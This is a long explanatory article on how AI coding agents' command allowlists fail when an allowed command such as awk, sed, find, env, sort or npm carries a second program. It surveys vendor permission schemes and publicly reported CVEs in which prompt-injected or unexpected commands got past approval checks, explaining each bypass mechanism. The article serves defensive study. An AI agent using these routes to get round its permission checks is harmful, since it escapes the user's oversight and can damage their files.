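# Embedded interpreters in allowlisted commands: how AI agents' permission checks handle a second language

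## How a permitted command can contain a second language

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. Agents that write code or manage files run commands constantly, and a user who had to approve each one would get little benefit from the agent. Developers therefore give agents an allowlist, a set of rules for which actions they may take without asking. A typical allowlist permits searching and reading files and listing directories. Whoever writes it assumes that a command's name is a fair guide to what it will do.

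Many ordinary commands can run instructions written in a second language. The text-processing tool awk, which comes with practically every Unix-like system, takes as its argument a program in awk's own language, and that program can start other programs. The part of awk that reads and carries out these instructions is called an embedded interpreter. Database clients, file-search tools and template tools also contain embedded interpreters, which can take their instructions from an argument or a file. Approving the outer command also approves whatever the inner instructions do, unless another defence stops them. The three main defences are to apply the permission rules to the inner instructions as well, to have the operating system confine the running process, or to cut the interpreter off from everything its task does not need.

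### From the model to the running program

A language model produces only text, so other software has to turn its proposals into actions. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of the rules people write to restrain agents, finds the same architecture in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. In each, ordinary software called the harness connects the model to a set of tools, one of which runs shell commands. The harness checks the actions the model proposes, runs them and returns the output to the model as text. The model then proposes its next step.

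A harness may hand the command to a shell, the program that interprets command lines. The target program may then receive something quite different from what the model wrote. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, comes from the GNU Project, whose *Shell Operation* lists seven steps. Bash reads the text, splits it into words and operators according to the quoting rules, and parses these into simple or compound commands. Next it performs expansions, which replace certain notations with other text, and sets up redirections, which connect a command's input or output to a file. It then executes the command. Afterwards it may wait for the command to finish and collect its exit status, a number that indicates success or failure.

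GNU's *Shell Expansions* lists the expansions in a fixed order: brace expansion; tilde, variable and arithmetic expansion together with command substitution; word splitting; filename expansion; and the removal of quotation marks. If an agent proposes `wc -l ~/notes/*.txt` to count the lines in some notes, the shell replaces the tilde with the path of the user's home directory and the pattern with the names of the matching files. If two files match, wc receives three arguments, where the proposed command had two. A checker that reads the command before the shell expands it must either predict these changes or decide without knowing the final arguments.

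The most important shell feature here is command substitution, in which the shell runs a command written inside the line and replaces it with its output. One line can therefore hold a nested command, meaning a command passed to another command that then runs it. In this sense, the shell is the first interpreter to process a proposed command.

Harness developers can run commands without a shell. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that most of the systems it examined start the program directly, through a library with shell processing switched off. Shell substitutions and the operators that chain commands then have no effect. But the target program still receives its arguments, and if one of them contains awk or SQL code that the program can interpret, the program still runs it.

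### Allowed, denied and everything else

The harness checks each proposed command against its rules before running it. Chen and Lin describe a scheme of three lists that they observed, with variations, across agents. The denylist names the actions an agent may not take, and it overrides the other lists. A command that matches the allowlist runs at once. Everything else goes to an evaluator, which is usually the user but in some newer designs is another language model. Users can normally edit the denylist and the allowlist, and some harnesses let them add a command to the allowlist mid-session so that they aren't asked about it again.

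Chen and Lin cite data showing that users accept 93% of approval requests, which they interpret as approval fatigue, with people agreeing to almost anything. The figure alone cannot prove carelessness, since most of the commands an agent proposes may well be harmless. But it does mean that the evaluator seldom stops anything, and users who approve requests all day have good reason to widen the allowlist.

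Chen and Lin also define rules and operations formally. A rule is a function *r*(*c*, *a*) that takes a command *c* and its list of arguments *a* and returns true or false. An operation is a function *o* that maps the system's state before the command, *s*, to its state afterwards, *s′* = *o*(*s*). The difficulty is that the rule checks the command as written, while the operation is determined only when the command runs. Chen and Lin wrote these definitions for denylists, but an allowlist rule has the same form.

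For a command such as wc, the gap between the two functions is small because the name and a few options nearly determine the operation. When a command has an embedded interpreter, one of its arguments is itself a program, so the name determines very little. A rule that checks only *c* therefore places almost no restriction on *o*. Such rules exist, and Trail of Bits illustrate the pattern with a short function that compares the command's name with a list of safe names and ignores the arguments. There is usually no further check after this one. In Chen and Lin's model, the shell and the programs beyond it faithfully execute whatever the harness lets through.

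### Four kinds of embedded interpreter

Embedded interpreters differ in what their languages can do, and the simplest kind exists to start other programs. The tool find searches a directory tree for files that meet some condition, and its -exec and -execdir actions run a command on each file it finds. GNU's *Single File*, a chapter of the find manual, has a harmless example:

`find . -name '*.h' -execdir diff -u '{}' /tmp/master ';'`

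This command compares every C header file in or below the current directory with a master copy. find treats everything after -execdir as a nested command until it reaches the semicolon, and replaces the braces with the name of the current file. The quotation marks keep the shell from interpreting the special characters itself. The line therefore contains shell syntax, find's language of conditions and actions, and a complete diff command. A rule that permits find by name also permits diff here, and would permit another program in its place.

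The find action -execdir runs a nested command in the directory that holds the file, while -exec runs it in the directory where the user started find. GNU calls -exec the insecure variant. -execdir also adds a prefix to each file name so that the nested program doesn't read it as an option. This guards against argument injection, which means supplying text that a program reads as an option where the designer expected plain data. But GNU's *Problems with -exec and filenames* adds that safety still depends on which program the user tells find to run. If that program is a shell, it can interpret punctuation in a file name as shell syntax.

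The related tool xargs reads a list of items, usually file names from another program, appends them to a command the user chooses, and runs the result as many times as the list requires, according to GNU's *xargs(1)*. Because the items arrive only at run time, part of the nested command is missing from the text a permission checker reviews. GNU's own list of xargs bugs states that nobody can use the tool securely, because another user of the machine can change the files after the list is made but before it is used. xargs also has an option that shows the user each command line and waits for a "y" before running it.

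awk and sed belong to a second group, the text-processing languages. Both read text line by line and change or summarise it according to a script, which the user commonly supplies as an argument. awk's language has variables, loops and functions, among them system(), which runs an operating-system command and then returns to the awk program. GNU, in *Input/Output Functions*, gives the example of a script that mails the administrator when it has finished its work. sed's language is terser and mostly serves for substitutions, but it too has commands that read other files, write to them or run external programs. GNU's *Command-Line Options* for sed describes a switch that makes sed reject any script containing those commands, and GNU's awk has a similar switch that disables system(). Both switches bear the name --sandbox. They are settings inside the interpreter, and have nothing to do with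 a sandbox in the usual sense of limits enforced by the operating system on the files, network and system functions a process and its children can use.

Query languages form a third group. The command-line client for the SQLite database, sqlite3, accepts an SQL query as an argument after the name of the database file, which lets scripts pipe the result into a tool such as awk. The client also accepts "dot-commands", which are instructions to the client itself and not part of SQL. PostgreSQL's client, *psql*, similarly has meta-commands and shell-like features that help users write scripts and automate tasks. A person who permits "database queries" may not have thought of this second set of instructions. For scripts from unknown or untrusted sources, sqlite3 has a safe mode that disables, among other things, every feature that reads or writes a file other than the main database.

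jq does similar work on JSON, a common text format for structured data. In the manual for jq (2025) a program is a "filter" that takes an input and produces an output, and the filter `map(.price) | add` adds up the prices in a list of products. The vertical bar in that filter passes values from one part of a jq program to the next. In the shell the same character connects two separate programs. The jq developers therefore advise users to put the filter in quotation marks. A crude checker that split commands at every vertical bar would find two commands here where the shell finds one. Such a parser mismatch, a disagreement between the checker and the program about what the same text means, is harmless in this case and would cost the user only a needless question. A mismatch in the other direction would let something through.

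The last group is template engines. A template is a text with gaps, such as a form letter or a configuration file, and the engine fills the gaps with values. Many engines also evaluate expressions, conditions and loops inside the gaps, which makes the template a program. What such a program can access varies widely between engines, as it does between SQL systems.

### Whose authority the inner instructions use

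On a Unix-like system, a program normally starts with the permissions of the user who launched it, and any program it starts inherits them. Permissions held this way, whether or not the task needs them, are called ambient authority. An agent that runs awk to add up a column of figures needs access to only one file, but the awk process also has permission to read the user's correspondence, overwrite their source code and use any passwords stored in their files.

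An inner program is limited by what its language can do and by the authority of the process running it, not by the name of the outer command. If the language can start other programs, the first limit largely disappears, because the inner program can run any other program installed on the machine. The process's authority is then the only firm limit, and by default it is the same as the user's.

The classic account of this problem is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. A user who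 had learned the name of the billing file entered it, and the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files to other directories, but users had good reasons to want them there. It could refuse only the directory that held the billing file, but someone might legitimately need to write to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the list would need updating whenever the staff added one. Each repair checks the text of a request, and careful rules for flexible commands tend to run into the same problems. Tymshare's rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s by the last time Hardy wrote them down.

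Hardy attributed the underlying fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources without being able to keep them apart. It should have used its own authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it intended. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are handles that both identify a resource and permit its use. The user would pass the compiler a handle to the output file instead of its name, and a user without access to the billing records would have no handle to them. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that access-control and capability systems are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal characterisation of a program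 free from confused deputy attacks.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, applies Hardy's story to agents and predicts that they will multiply confusable deputies. The comparison is good but needs adjusting. Hardy's compiler held a licence that its user lacked, whereas awk run by an agent generally has no more permissions than the user. The party without authority is whoever wrote the text that the agent is following. The agent and its harness together are the deputy, since they act with the user's permissions while taking instructions from elsewhere.

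### Two sources of unwanted commands

Those instructions usually arrive by prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a file, web page or message as if it were an instruction from its user. Trail of Bits found that such text works when placed in code comments, rule files written for agents, public repositories and program logs, all of which coding agents routinely read. Chen and Lin therefore assume that an attacker can dictate any command that reaches the harness and knows the permission rules. The second assumption is realistic because many projects store those rules alongside their source code, where anyone who can read the code can read them.

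An agent can also produce an unwanted command without an attacker, when a rule blocks the obvious way to finish its task and the agent tries another.

### Restricted shells, sudo and GTFOBins

System administrators faced the same problem with human users long before AI agents. One early answer was the restricted shell, a mode of Bash that gives users a more controlled environment than the ordinary shell. GNU's *The Restricted Shell* lists what the mode forbids, including changing directory, altering the variable that determines where the shell looks for programs, and naming a command by its full path. These restrictions are meant to limit the user to a fixed set of programs chosen by the administrator. But they apply only to the shell, not to the processes it starts. Oracle's manual page for Bash notes that when a restricted shell runs a script, it turns the restrictions off in the new shell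 that executes the script. The administrator therefore has to consider everything a program can do before allowing it.

The tool sudo is closer to an agent's allowlist, because it lets an administrator specify which commands a user may run with someone else's authority, usually that of root, the account with full control of the machine. Many useful programs, including text editors, have a "shell escape", which lets the user run other commands from inside the program. If sudo runs the program as root, those commands run as root too. According to the sudo manual, once sudo has started a program, that program can do anything, including run other programs.

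The sudo developers offer four responses to shell escapes and acknowledge that each has limits. An administrator can permit only programs without a shell escape, but this is often unworkable because so many programs have one. sudo can log the additional commands, but logging doesn't block them. It can also prevent a program from starting any other program. Finally, it can intercept each attempt to start a new program and apply the rules again, which comes closest to what agent developers now attempt when they check inner commands. Interception does not work with every program, and it does not cover commands built into a shell or stop a shell from reading and writing sensitive files. The command might also change between the check and execution, a gap the developers narrowed in version 1.9.12 for one of the two interception methods. They also warn that a program running as root can still overwrite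 files even when shell escapes are under control.

For editors, the recommended approach is instead to use sudoedit, which makes a temporary copy of the protected file, runs the editor on the copy with the user's ordinary permissions, and then writes the result back. A shell opened from that editor gives the user no extra permissions, because the editor doesn't run as root.

The sudo manual also describes rules that permit all commands except a few as "advisory at best", since a user can run an excluded program under another name or from inside an editor. Rules that use patterns to restrict arguments can also permit too much. sudo compares the arguments as one string, so a wildcard can match across the space between two words, and a rule intended to permit one file may permit several.

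GTFOBins is a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs whose features can defeat local restrictions on a badly configured machine. Its repository dates from May 2018, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Most of its entries describe documented behaviour rather than bugs. Trail of Bits advises developers who rely on a list of safe commands to audit it regularly against such catalogues, and advises people who test agents to make the same comparison.

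## How agent permission rules treat nested commands today

Most coding agents first split a proposed command line into separate shell commands, then check each one against their rules, so that permission for the first does not extend to the second. The products differ considerably in which nested commands they look for and in what their vendors promise. Vendors also revise their rules often, so a description can go out of date within a month.

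### Claude Code, step by step

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule, according to Anthropic's documentation of 31 October 2026, which covers versions up to 2.1.292. An allow rule lets an action go ahead without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Each rule names a tool and usually a pattern. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` covers Bash commands that begin with `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. Claude Code checks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The harness enforces these rules, so instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but not what the harness allows.

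When the model proposes a command, Claude Code splits it at shell operators, such as semicolons and vertical bars, and runs it without a prompt only if every part is separately approved. Deny and ask rules apply more broadly than allow rules, since a single matching part triggers them, even inside a command substitution or loop body. This difference is sensible because an overly broad allow rule can lead to the loss of a user's files, whereas an overly broad deny rule is a minor inconvenience.

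Next, Claude Code removes certain wrappers, which are commands that run another command under some condition. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests but stops them after thirty seconds. Once `timeout 30` is removed, the rule for `npm test` matches. The list has eight wrappers, and users can't add to it. Claude Code also removes xargs, but only when xargs has no options. Otherwise, Claude Code treats the whole text as an xargs command, so an allow rule for the inner command doesn't approve it. Anthropic gives no reason, but finding where the inner command begins would require distinguishing xargs options that take a value from those that don't.

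Claude Code handles variable assignments at the start of a command similarly. It ignores assignments to a few variables that it treats as harmless. If the command sets any other variable first, allow rules no longer match it, but deny and ask rules still do.

The rest of the check is a comparison of text. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, including spaces, so the words before the first asterisk largely determine what the rule permits. `Bash(git log *)` permits only the command that shows a project's history, but `Bash(git *)` permits everything the version-control tool git can do. If a user puts the asterisk before the subcommand, Claude Code displays a warning at startup, because the asterisk could then stand for an option that makes git run another program. Anthropic calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and gives the example of a rule for limiting the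 download tool curl to one website. That rule has much the same problem as argument patterns in sudo.

Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including ls, cat, grep and find, without a permission rule or a prompt. The exceptions depend on what each command can do. If a command such as find or sed has options that write files or run programs, an unquoted wildcard triggers a prompt, because the shell expands wildcards only after the check and a filename could be read as an option. A line that changes to a different directory and runs git there also triggers a prompt, because git can run hooks, which are scripts that belong to a particular copy of a project and don't appear in the text of the command.

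Claude Code asks the user for approval when it can't fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters, which is more than its analysis can handle. Asking is the right default, though approval fatigue makes the user's answer a weak safeguard.

### find, watch and the environment runners

In Claude Code, a rule such as `Bash(find *)` matches the text of every find command but can't approve some of them. The exceptions are commands with an action that runs another command, deletes files or writes them, and commands that read their list of search paths from a file. In Manual mode, where the user decides, these all bring up a prompt.

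The exception exists because a person who permits find has a search in mind, not the nested command that may follow -execdir. As documented, Claude Code withholds the general approval and leaves the user to review the command, without checking the nested command against the other allow rules. Anthropic treats several commands that exist to run other commands the same way, including watch, which repeats a command at intervals.

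A user who wants one command to run unprompted can write a rule with its exact text. For example, `Bash(find build -type f -delete)` lets the agent delete the files in the build directory and nothing else. But if the command contains an asterisk, Claude Code reads the rule as a wildcard pattern and still prompts the user. The user must then approve the command every time or write a permission hook, a script that receives the full command before any prompt appears and can allow it, block it or force a prompt. A deny rule still applies even if the hook allows the command.

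The documented exception for find has grown. On 25 May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed only -exec and -delete. By the end of October it also listed actions that write files and the option that reads search paths from a file. Anthropic may have changed the software or only described it more fully. Either way, someone had to go through find's features and decide which ones would surprise a person who permits find, and every other flexible command needs the same work.

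Environment runners, such as devbox and docker exec, run a command inside a prepared development environment or a container. If a user writes a Claude Code rule with an asterisk after `devbox run`, the rule approves any command that follows. Claude Code doesn't remove the runner, as it does with timeout, or withhold general approval, as it does with watch. Anthropic documents this and advises users to write a rule, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`, for each inner command.

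Anthropic does not explain why the runners are on neither list. One plausible reason for not removing them is that a runner, unlike a wrapper such as timeout, changes which programs and files the inner command will find. Permission to run the tests on the user's own machine need not extend to every container the user can reach. That reasoning does not justify letting a broad rule approve anything a runner runs. Convenience more likely explains that choice, since a developer who works inside such an environment puts the runner in front of nearly every command.

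### Parsers and patterns in other agents

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a similar scheme for its Copilot agent. Claude and Codex sessions hosted in VS Code have their own permission modes. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, as of 18 November 2026, the editor automatically runs a compound command only if every subcommand matches a rule that approves it and none matches a rule that requires approval. Users can also apply a rule to the whole command line.

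VS Code finds subcommands using Bash and PowerShell grammars written for tree-sitter, a parsing library, and warns that they might not identify every subcommand. It also uses the Bash grammar for zsh and fish, two alternatives to Bash, which is an acknowledged source of parsing errors because the grammar can miss differences in syntax. A subcommand that the parser misses can run without a prompt.

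OpenAI's Codex uses a parser for a narrower purpose: to recognise commands safe enough to run without approval. In July 2025, OpenAI extended this check to lines that join several commands, provided every command is safe (OpenAI, 2025). The check still rejected any line containing a subshell, a group of commands that the shell runs in a separate process, even if those commands were harmless. The developers left that for a later change, so users had to answer some unnecessary prompts in the meantime, which is a tolerable way for a list of safe commands to fail.

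OpenCode goes further and refuses to run commands it can't analyse. OpenCode's *Permissions*, as of 25 November 2026, describes a built-in scanner for Bash, Zsh, PowerShell and the standard Unix shell. If a command has faulty syntax, or builds part of itself at run time in a way the scanner can't safely analyse, OpenCode returns an error instead of running it. This avoids relying on the user's judgment, but it also blocks some legitimate commands that Claude Code would have asked the user to approve. The 26 October version of *Permissions* still listed the scanner as an experimental option, with a tree-sitter parser as the default.

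Zed, another code editor, lets users write rules as regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. One example in Zed's *Tool Permissions*, as of 30 July 2026, is `^cargo\s+(build|test|check)`, which approves three subcommands of cargo, the build tool for the Rust language. The caret means the match must begin at the start of the command, but the pattern doesn't restrict what comes after the match, so any arguments may follow. Zed splits chained commands and checks each part against the patterns.

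A pattern without a caret can match anywhere in the text. If a user denies the word rm, the deletion command, the pattern also catches rm as a nested command, as long as the name appears literally in another command's arguments. It also blocks a harmless search for the word "rm" in a document, because a regular expression matches the name whether it is a command or data.

### What a match permits

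The same rule can have very different effects in different products. Claude Code and Zed follow Chen and Lin's scheme, in which a prohibition always takes precedence. According to OpenAI, Codex applies the strictest matching rule, which has much the same effect. In VS Code, a rule set to `false` makes the editor ask for approval, and the user can still allow the command. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so a broad permission placed after a narrow prohibition cancels the prohibition. However, an organisation can add policies that a project's settings cannot override.

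According to OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy*, a Codex rule lists the words a command must begin with, and the harness compares them in order. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, gives a rule that permits `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which show proposed changes on GitHub. Comparing word by word avoids sudo's trouble with wildcards. But such a rule constrains only the beginning of the command, so one that listed only `awk` would approve any awk program.

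Such a mistake matters more in Codex than elsewhere because a careless allow rule could remove both the approval prompt and the sandbox. By default, Codex runs commands in the working directory without asking and relies on a sandbox to limit them. OpenAI uses allow rules mainly to let common commands run outside that sandbox without approval.

Codex also has a stricter setting called "untrusted". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of 7 June 2026, this setting automatically runs only read operations known to be safe and asks about any command that could change something or cause another program to run. OpenAI's examples include git commands with options that redirect output or override git's configuration, so the check must look at a command's options as well as its name.

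In Copilot sessions in VS Code, the harness can approve read-only commands, and any command that runs in a sandbox, before it checks the user's terminal rules. When it does, no prompt appears, even if a rule requires one. A user who wrote such a rule for a command they distrust might reasonably expect to see every use of it. VS Code cautions that approval rules are no substitute for sandboxing.

Default permissions matter as much as the quality of the parser. Zed asks before running a command unless the user has decided otherwise, and its only built-in prohibitions are against recursively deleting a few critical directories, such as the user's home directory. OpenCode, by contrast, allows every action on every resource by default and asks only before reading certain files that tend to hold passwords and keys. Unless the user adds rules, how well its scanner finds nested commands hardly matters,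 because almost all of them are already allowed.

OpenCode's plan agent can use the editing tools only on its own plan files, but the base policy still lets it run shell commands, which can write files. Claude Code closes part of this gap by checking the files named in shell redirections against its editing rules.

### What the vendors promise

Most of these vendors say that their rules are no guarantee. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for Bash covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". As with exclusions in sudo, denying a program blocks only certain ways of writing the command. The section on Bash rules in Anthropic's documentation did not include this warning in May 2026. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is written.

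Rules about files have a similar limit. In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a file covers the built-in file tools, redirection targets, and common commands such as cat and sed, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic also describes the boundary around the agent's starting folder as a permission prompt.

VS Code calls terminal approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and recommends a sandbox or a container where prompt injection is a concern. Zed wrote, when announcing its own sandbox (on by default from version 1.14), that detailed rules "work well as a guideline" for a well-aligned agent but fail immediately against even a moderately sophisticated attacker. OpenCode's *Security* describes the permission system as "a UX feature" that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing and is not meant to isolate anything. OpenAI makes no comparable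 statement about the Codex rules, but it treats the sandbox as the technical boundary.

These disclaimers are welcome, but Anthropic's sentence about security boundaries covers only deny and ask rules, not allow rules. A deny rule fails when a forbidden program runs in a form the rule doesn't match, whereas an allow rule can match correctly and still fail because the permitted program does more than its name suggests.

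None of the five vendors documents a general method for checking a program written in awk, SQL or jq. Better shell parsing would not provide one, because Bash's grammar treats a quoted awk program as a single argument. The harness would need a second parser to determine what the program does. Anthropic's exception for find comes closest, because it relies on the specific language of that command. When the harness doesn't support the inner language, an allow rule that ends in an asterisk accepts the inner program along with the rest of the text.

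As documented on the dates given, the five products compare as follows.

| Product and date | Text that the rules match | Does the harness find nested commands? | Program in an unknown inner language | Does the vendor call the rules a security boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 31 October 2026 | Each shell command, after splitting and without certain wrappers | Yes, behind shell operators and listed wrappers; deny and ask rules also reach substitutions and loops | Not stated; an asterisk in an allow rule matches any text | No, for deny and ask rules; not stated for allow rules |
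| Codex, 7 June 2026 | The first words of a command, in order | The safe-command check handles chains, but in July 2025 it turned down subshells; not stated for rules | Not stated for rules; the "untrusted" setting asks unless it knows the command to be a safe read | Not stated; OpenAI assigns that role to the sandbox |
| VS Code, 18 November 2026 | Each subcommand, or the whole line if the user chooses | Yes, but the parser may miss some | Not stated | No |
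| Zed, 30 July 2026 | The command string and each command in a chain | Yes, in chains; otherwise not stated | Not stated | No; Zed calls them a guideline |
| OpenCode, 25 November 2026 | Each command that the scanner extracts | Yes, in compound commands; an error if the scanner can't safely analyse the line | Not stated | No; OpenCode calls them a UX feature |

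## Publicly reported failures

Between August 2025 and October 2026, researchers reported many ways to get a command past an agent's permission check. The vendor usually fixes such a flaw and publishes an advisory, a short notice of the affected versions and the possible harm. Most of these flaws have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register run by the non-profit MITRE. Others have only a GitHub identifier, which begins with GHSA. Advisories seldom explain the faulty code, so in several cases the cause given here is inferred from a sentence or two in the advisory.

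The failures involving embedded interpreters have three main causes. Some harnesses did not detect that an argument or a file contained instructions. Others detected the inner language but parsed it incorrectly. In a few cases, the allowlist included a program whose purpose is to run whatever code it receives. Harnesses also misread the outer shell's syntax, but this is a separate problem because a better shell parser could solve much of it without parsing awk or sed.

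### Unrecognised instructions

If the user had turned on automatic approval, Roo Code, an open-source coding agent that works inside an editor, ran commands on a default list without asking. The list included npm install, which downloads the JavaScript packages a project needs. The command can also run scripts that come with the project or its packages, as the open-source vulnerability database OSV explains in *CVE-2025-58374* (2025). A malicious project could therefore run its own code when the agent ran npm install. Roo Code's developers had treated installation as a fixed action, although the project determines part of what happens. The scripts don't appear in the command line, so even a perfect command parser would not have detected them.

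Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral AI, had a similar flaw involving git. A project's git settings can name a program for git to run, and Vibe called git to check the project's status without disabling that feature. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2026-67623*), using any Vibe command inside a malicious project was enough to run the attacker's program with the user's full permissions. Vibe's own code ran git, so there was no command from the model for a permission check to review.

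OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Operators can list programs that it may run without approval, and they might include sort, which puts lines of text in order. Sort has an option that names another program to do its compression, and OpenClaw's check did not treat that program as a nested command. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22169* (2026) notes that sort is not on the list by default, so only operators who had added it were exposed. Approving programs by name is risky even for simple tools, because few people who use sort have any reason to learn that it can start other programs.

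The earliest of the Claude Code advisories, GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), is harder to classify because it doesn't name the commands involved. It attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands, which let the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. An attacker first had to get untrusted text into the model's context. Some programs can send data without an embedded interpreter, so the mistake may have been listing a command as safe without considering everything it could do. Anthropic has since forced all users off the affected versions.

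### Misread inner languages

Claude Code's handling of sed failed twice. Claude Code tried to identify read-only sed commands so that it could run them without a prompt. An error in parsing sed commands let some that wrote files pass as read-only, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025). This could have allowed writes to any file on the machine. Adam Chester of the security firm SpecterOps reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.31.

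GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes another failure, in commands that pipe text to sed. It affected people who had turned on "accept edits", a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking each time. They would have expected the edits to stay inside the project, but sed could write outside it and to the folder that holds Claude Code's own settings. Part of the fault may lie in how Claude Code read the pipe, which is shell syntax. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.55, so it was still present after the earlier correction to the sed parser.

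MITRE's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes a parsing error that let the search tool `find` start untrusted commands without the usual approval prompt. As with the default-list flaw, an attacker needed a way to get text into the model's context. Anthropic fixed the error in version 2.0.72.

Anthropic could have avoided these three flaws by having Claude Code ask for approval every time it used sed or find. But Anthropic wanted to spare users prompts for harmless commands, which required an accurate model of each tool's language. The developers got these languages wrong several times, even though both are small compared with awk or SQL.

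OpenClaw's policy check mishandled env, a command that runs another program with altered environment variables. One of env's options takes a whole command as a single string and splits it into words. According to GitLab's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m* (2026), the check parsed this string differently from env, so a shell could run that the check did not detect. This parser mismatch is dangerous, unlike the one in which a crude checker splits a jq filter in two.

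GitLab's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj* (2026) describes a related error in counting layers. OpenClaw checked nested wrappers for a shell only to a certain depth. Beyond that depth, it missed the shell but still matched the command to the allowlist, so the operator never saw the expected prompt. A checker has to limit how many layers it unwraps, but it should refer commands that exceed the limit to the user, as Claude Code does with commands too long for it to analyse.

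Another OpenClaw flaw was a coding mistake in a sound design. A shell can accept a whole command line as an argument, and OpenClaw's parser handled each way of writing this as a separate case. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53866* describes one case that did not receive the allowlist decision it should have. The developers had missed a branch, which is easy to do in a parser with many of them.

### General interpreters on the allowlist

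A rule that permits a general interpreter, such as Python, permits nearly everything. OpenClaw had specific profiles for some of the programs an operator could list as safe and used a permissive default profile for the rest. If an operator listed a general interpreter, the default profile let the interpreter run code written directly in the command (GitLab, *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2*, 2026).

The advisory describes the impact as limited to non-default or misconfigured installations, because an operator had to add the interpreter deliberately. That is a fair point about how many people were exposed, but an operator who adds a program to a list of safe ones may assume that the harness will restrict it to safe uses. OpenClaw could have refused any program it had no profile for.

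Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models, had a similar flaw. Its users can connect a model to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and can do so by giving Flowise a command that starts the tool's server on the same machine. Flowise screened these commands for injected shell syntax and for arguments that referred to local files, and it had a predefined list of safe commands.

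MITRE's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) confirms that the list itself was unsafe. Its example is a JavaScript package runner with an option that executes code supplied as an argument. Anyone with an account could use it to run commands on the server. The attack needed no prompt injection because a logged-in user chose the command, but the developers had made the same assumption as someone who allowlists an agent's commands by name.

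Flowise fixed that flaw in version 3.1.0. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026) reported another flaw in the same feature, which let logged-in users run commands by manipulating arguments and environment variables. Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.3. An interpreter takes instructions from several sources, and restricting one leaves the others open.

### Errors in reading the outer shell

zeptoclaw, an agent written in Rust, had one of the simplest checks. The security company Mondoo reproduces the code, which splits the command at spaces, takes the first word, strips off any directory path and looks for the result on the allowlist. In strict mode, zeptoclaw rejects the command if the word isn't there. If it is, nothing compares the rest of the line with the allowlist, even when shell operators add further commands. Trail of Bits illustrated much the same pattern.

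zeptoclaw also had a denylist, which ran first, but GitLab's *GHSA-5wp8-q9mx-8jx8* (2026) reports that attackers could get past both. Some of the forbidden patterns described ways of passing code to an interpreter and did not cover every form the options could take. Others contained literal file names, which the shell can also produce by expanding a wildcard after the check. Version 0.6.2 fixed the flaw.

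Claude Code's most serious shell error came from misparsing single-letter command options and `IFS`, the shell variable that determines which characters separate words. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), these parsing errors allowed arbitrary code to run despite the read-only check. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported them. Because the target program, not Bash, interprets the options, a better shell parser would have fixed only part of the problem.

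Several later flaws involved shell expansion. In one, OpenClaw checked some arguments before the shell expanded them. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026), a value that looked like an ordinary argument could then expand into several words, and the program would treat one of them as a file to open. The flaw affected commands that OpenClaw ran on a paired Unix-like machine, but it did not let an outsider take over the machine.

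GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, failed to account for Bash's ability to transform a variable's value while expanding it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-29783*, an attacker who could influence the agent's commands could use this feature to run hidden ones. GitHub fixed the flaw in March 2026, and Mistral fixed a similar one in Vibe six months later. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten* that Vibe's tree-sitter parser recognised only the permitted command at the end of the line, while Bash also ran a command concealed in a variable. The parser treated the variable's value as plain data, which it was until Bash transformed it. The Vibe flaw suggests that VS Code's warning about its own tree-sitter grammars describes a real risk.

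Roo Code has two shell flaws that its developers will not fix, because they archived the project on 16 May 2026, a day after releasing version 3.54.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108* describes a parser that replaced part of the command with placeholders before it had finished searching for nested commands. The other flaw, published in an advisory in October, was in how Roo Code removed redirections before checking the allowlist. Its search pattern removed too much, so Roo Code checked a different command from the one Bash ran, and a forbidden command could run if the user had turned on automatic approval. People can still install Roo Code, but Cornelißen advises them to switch to a maintained agent.

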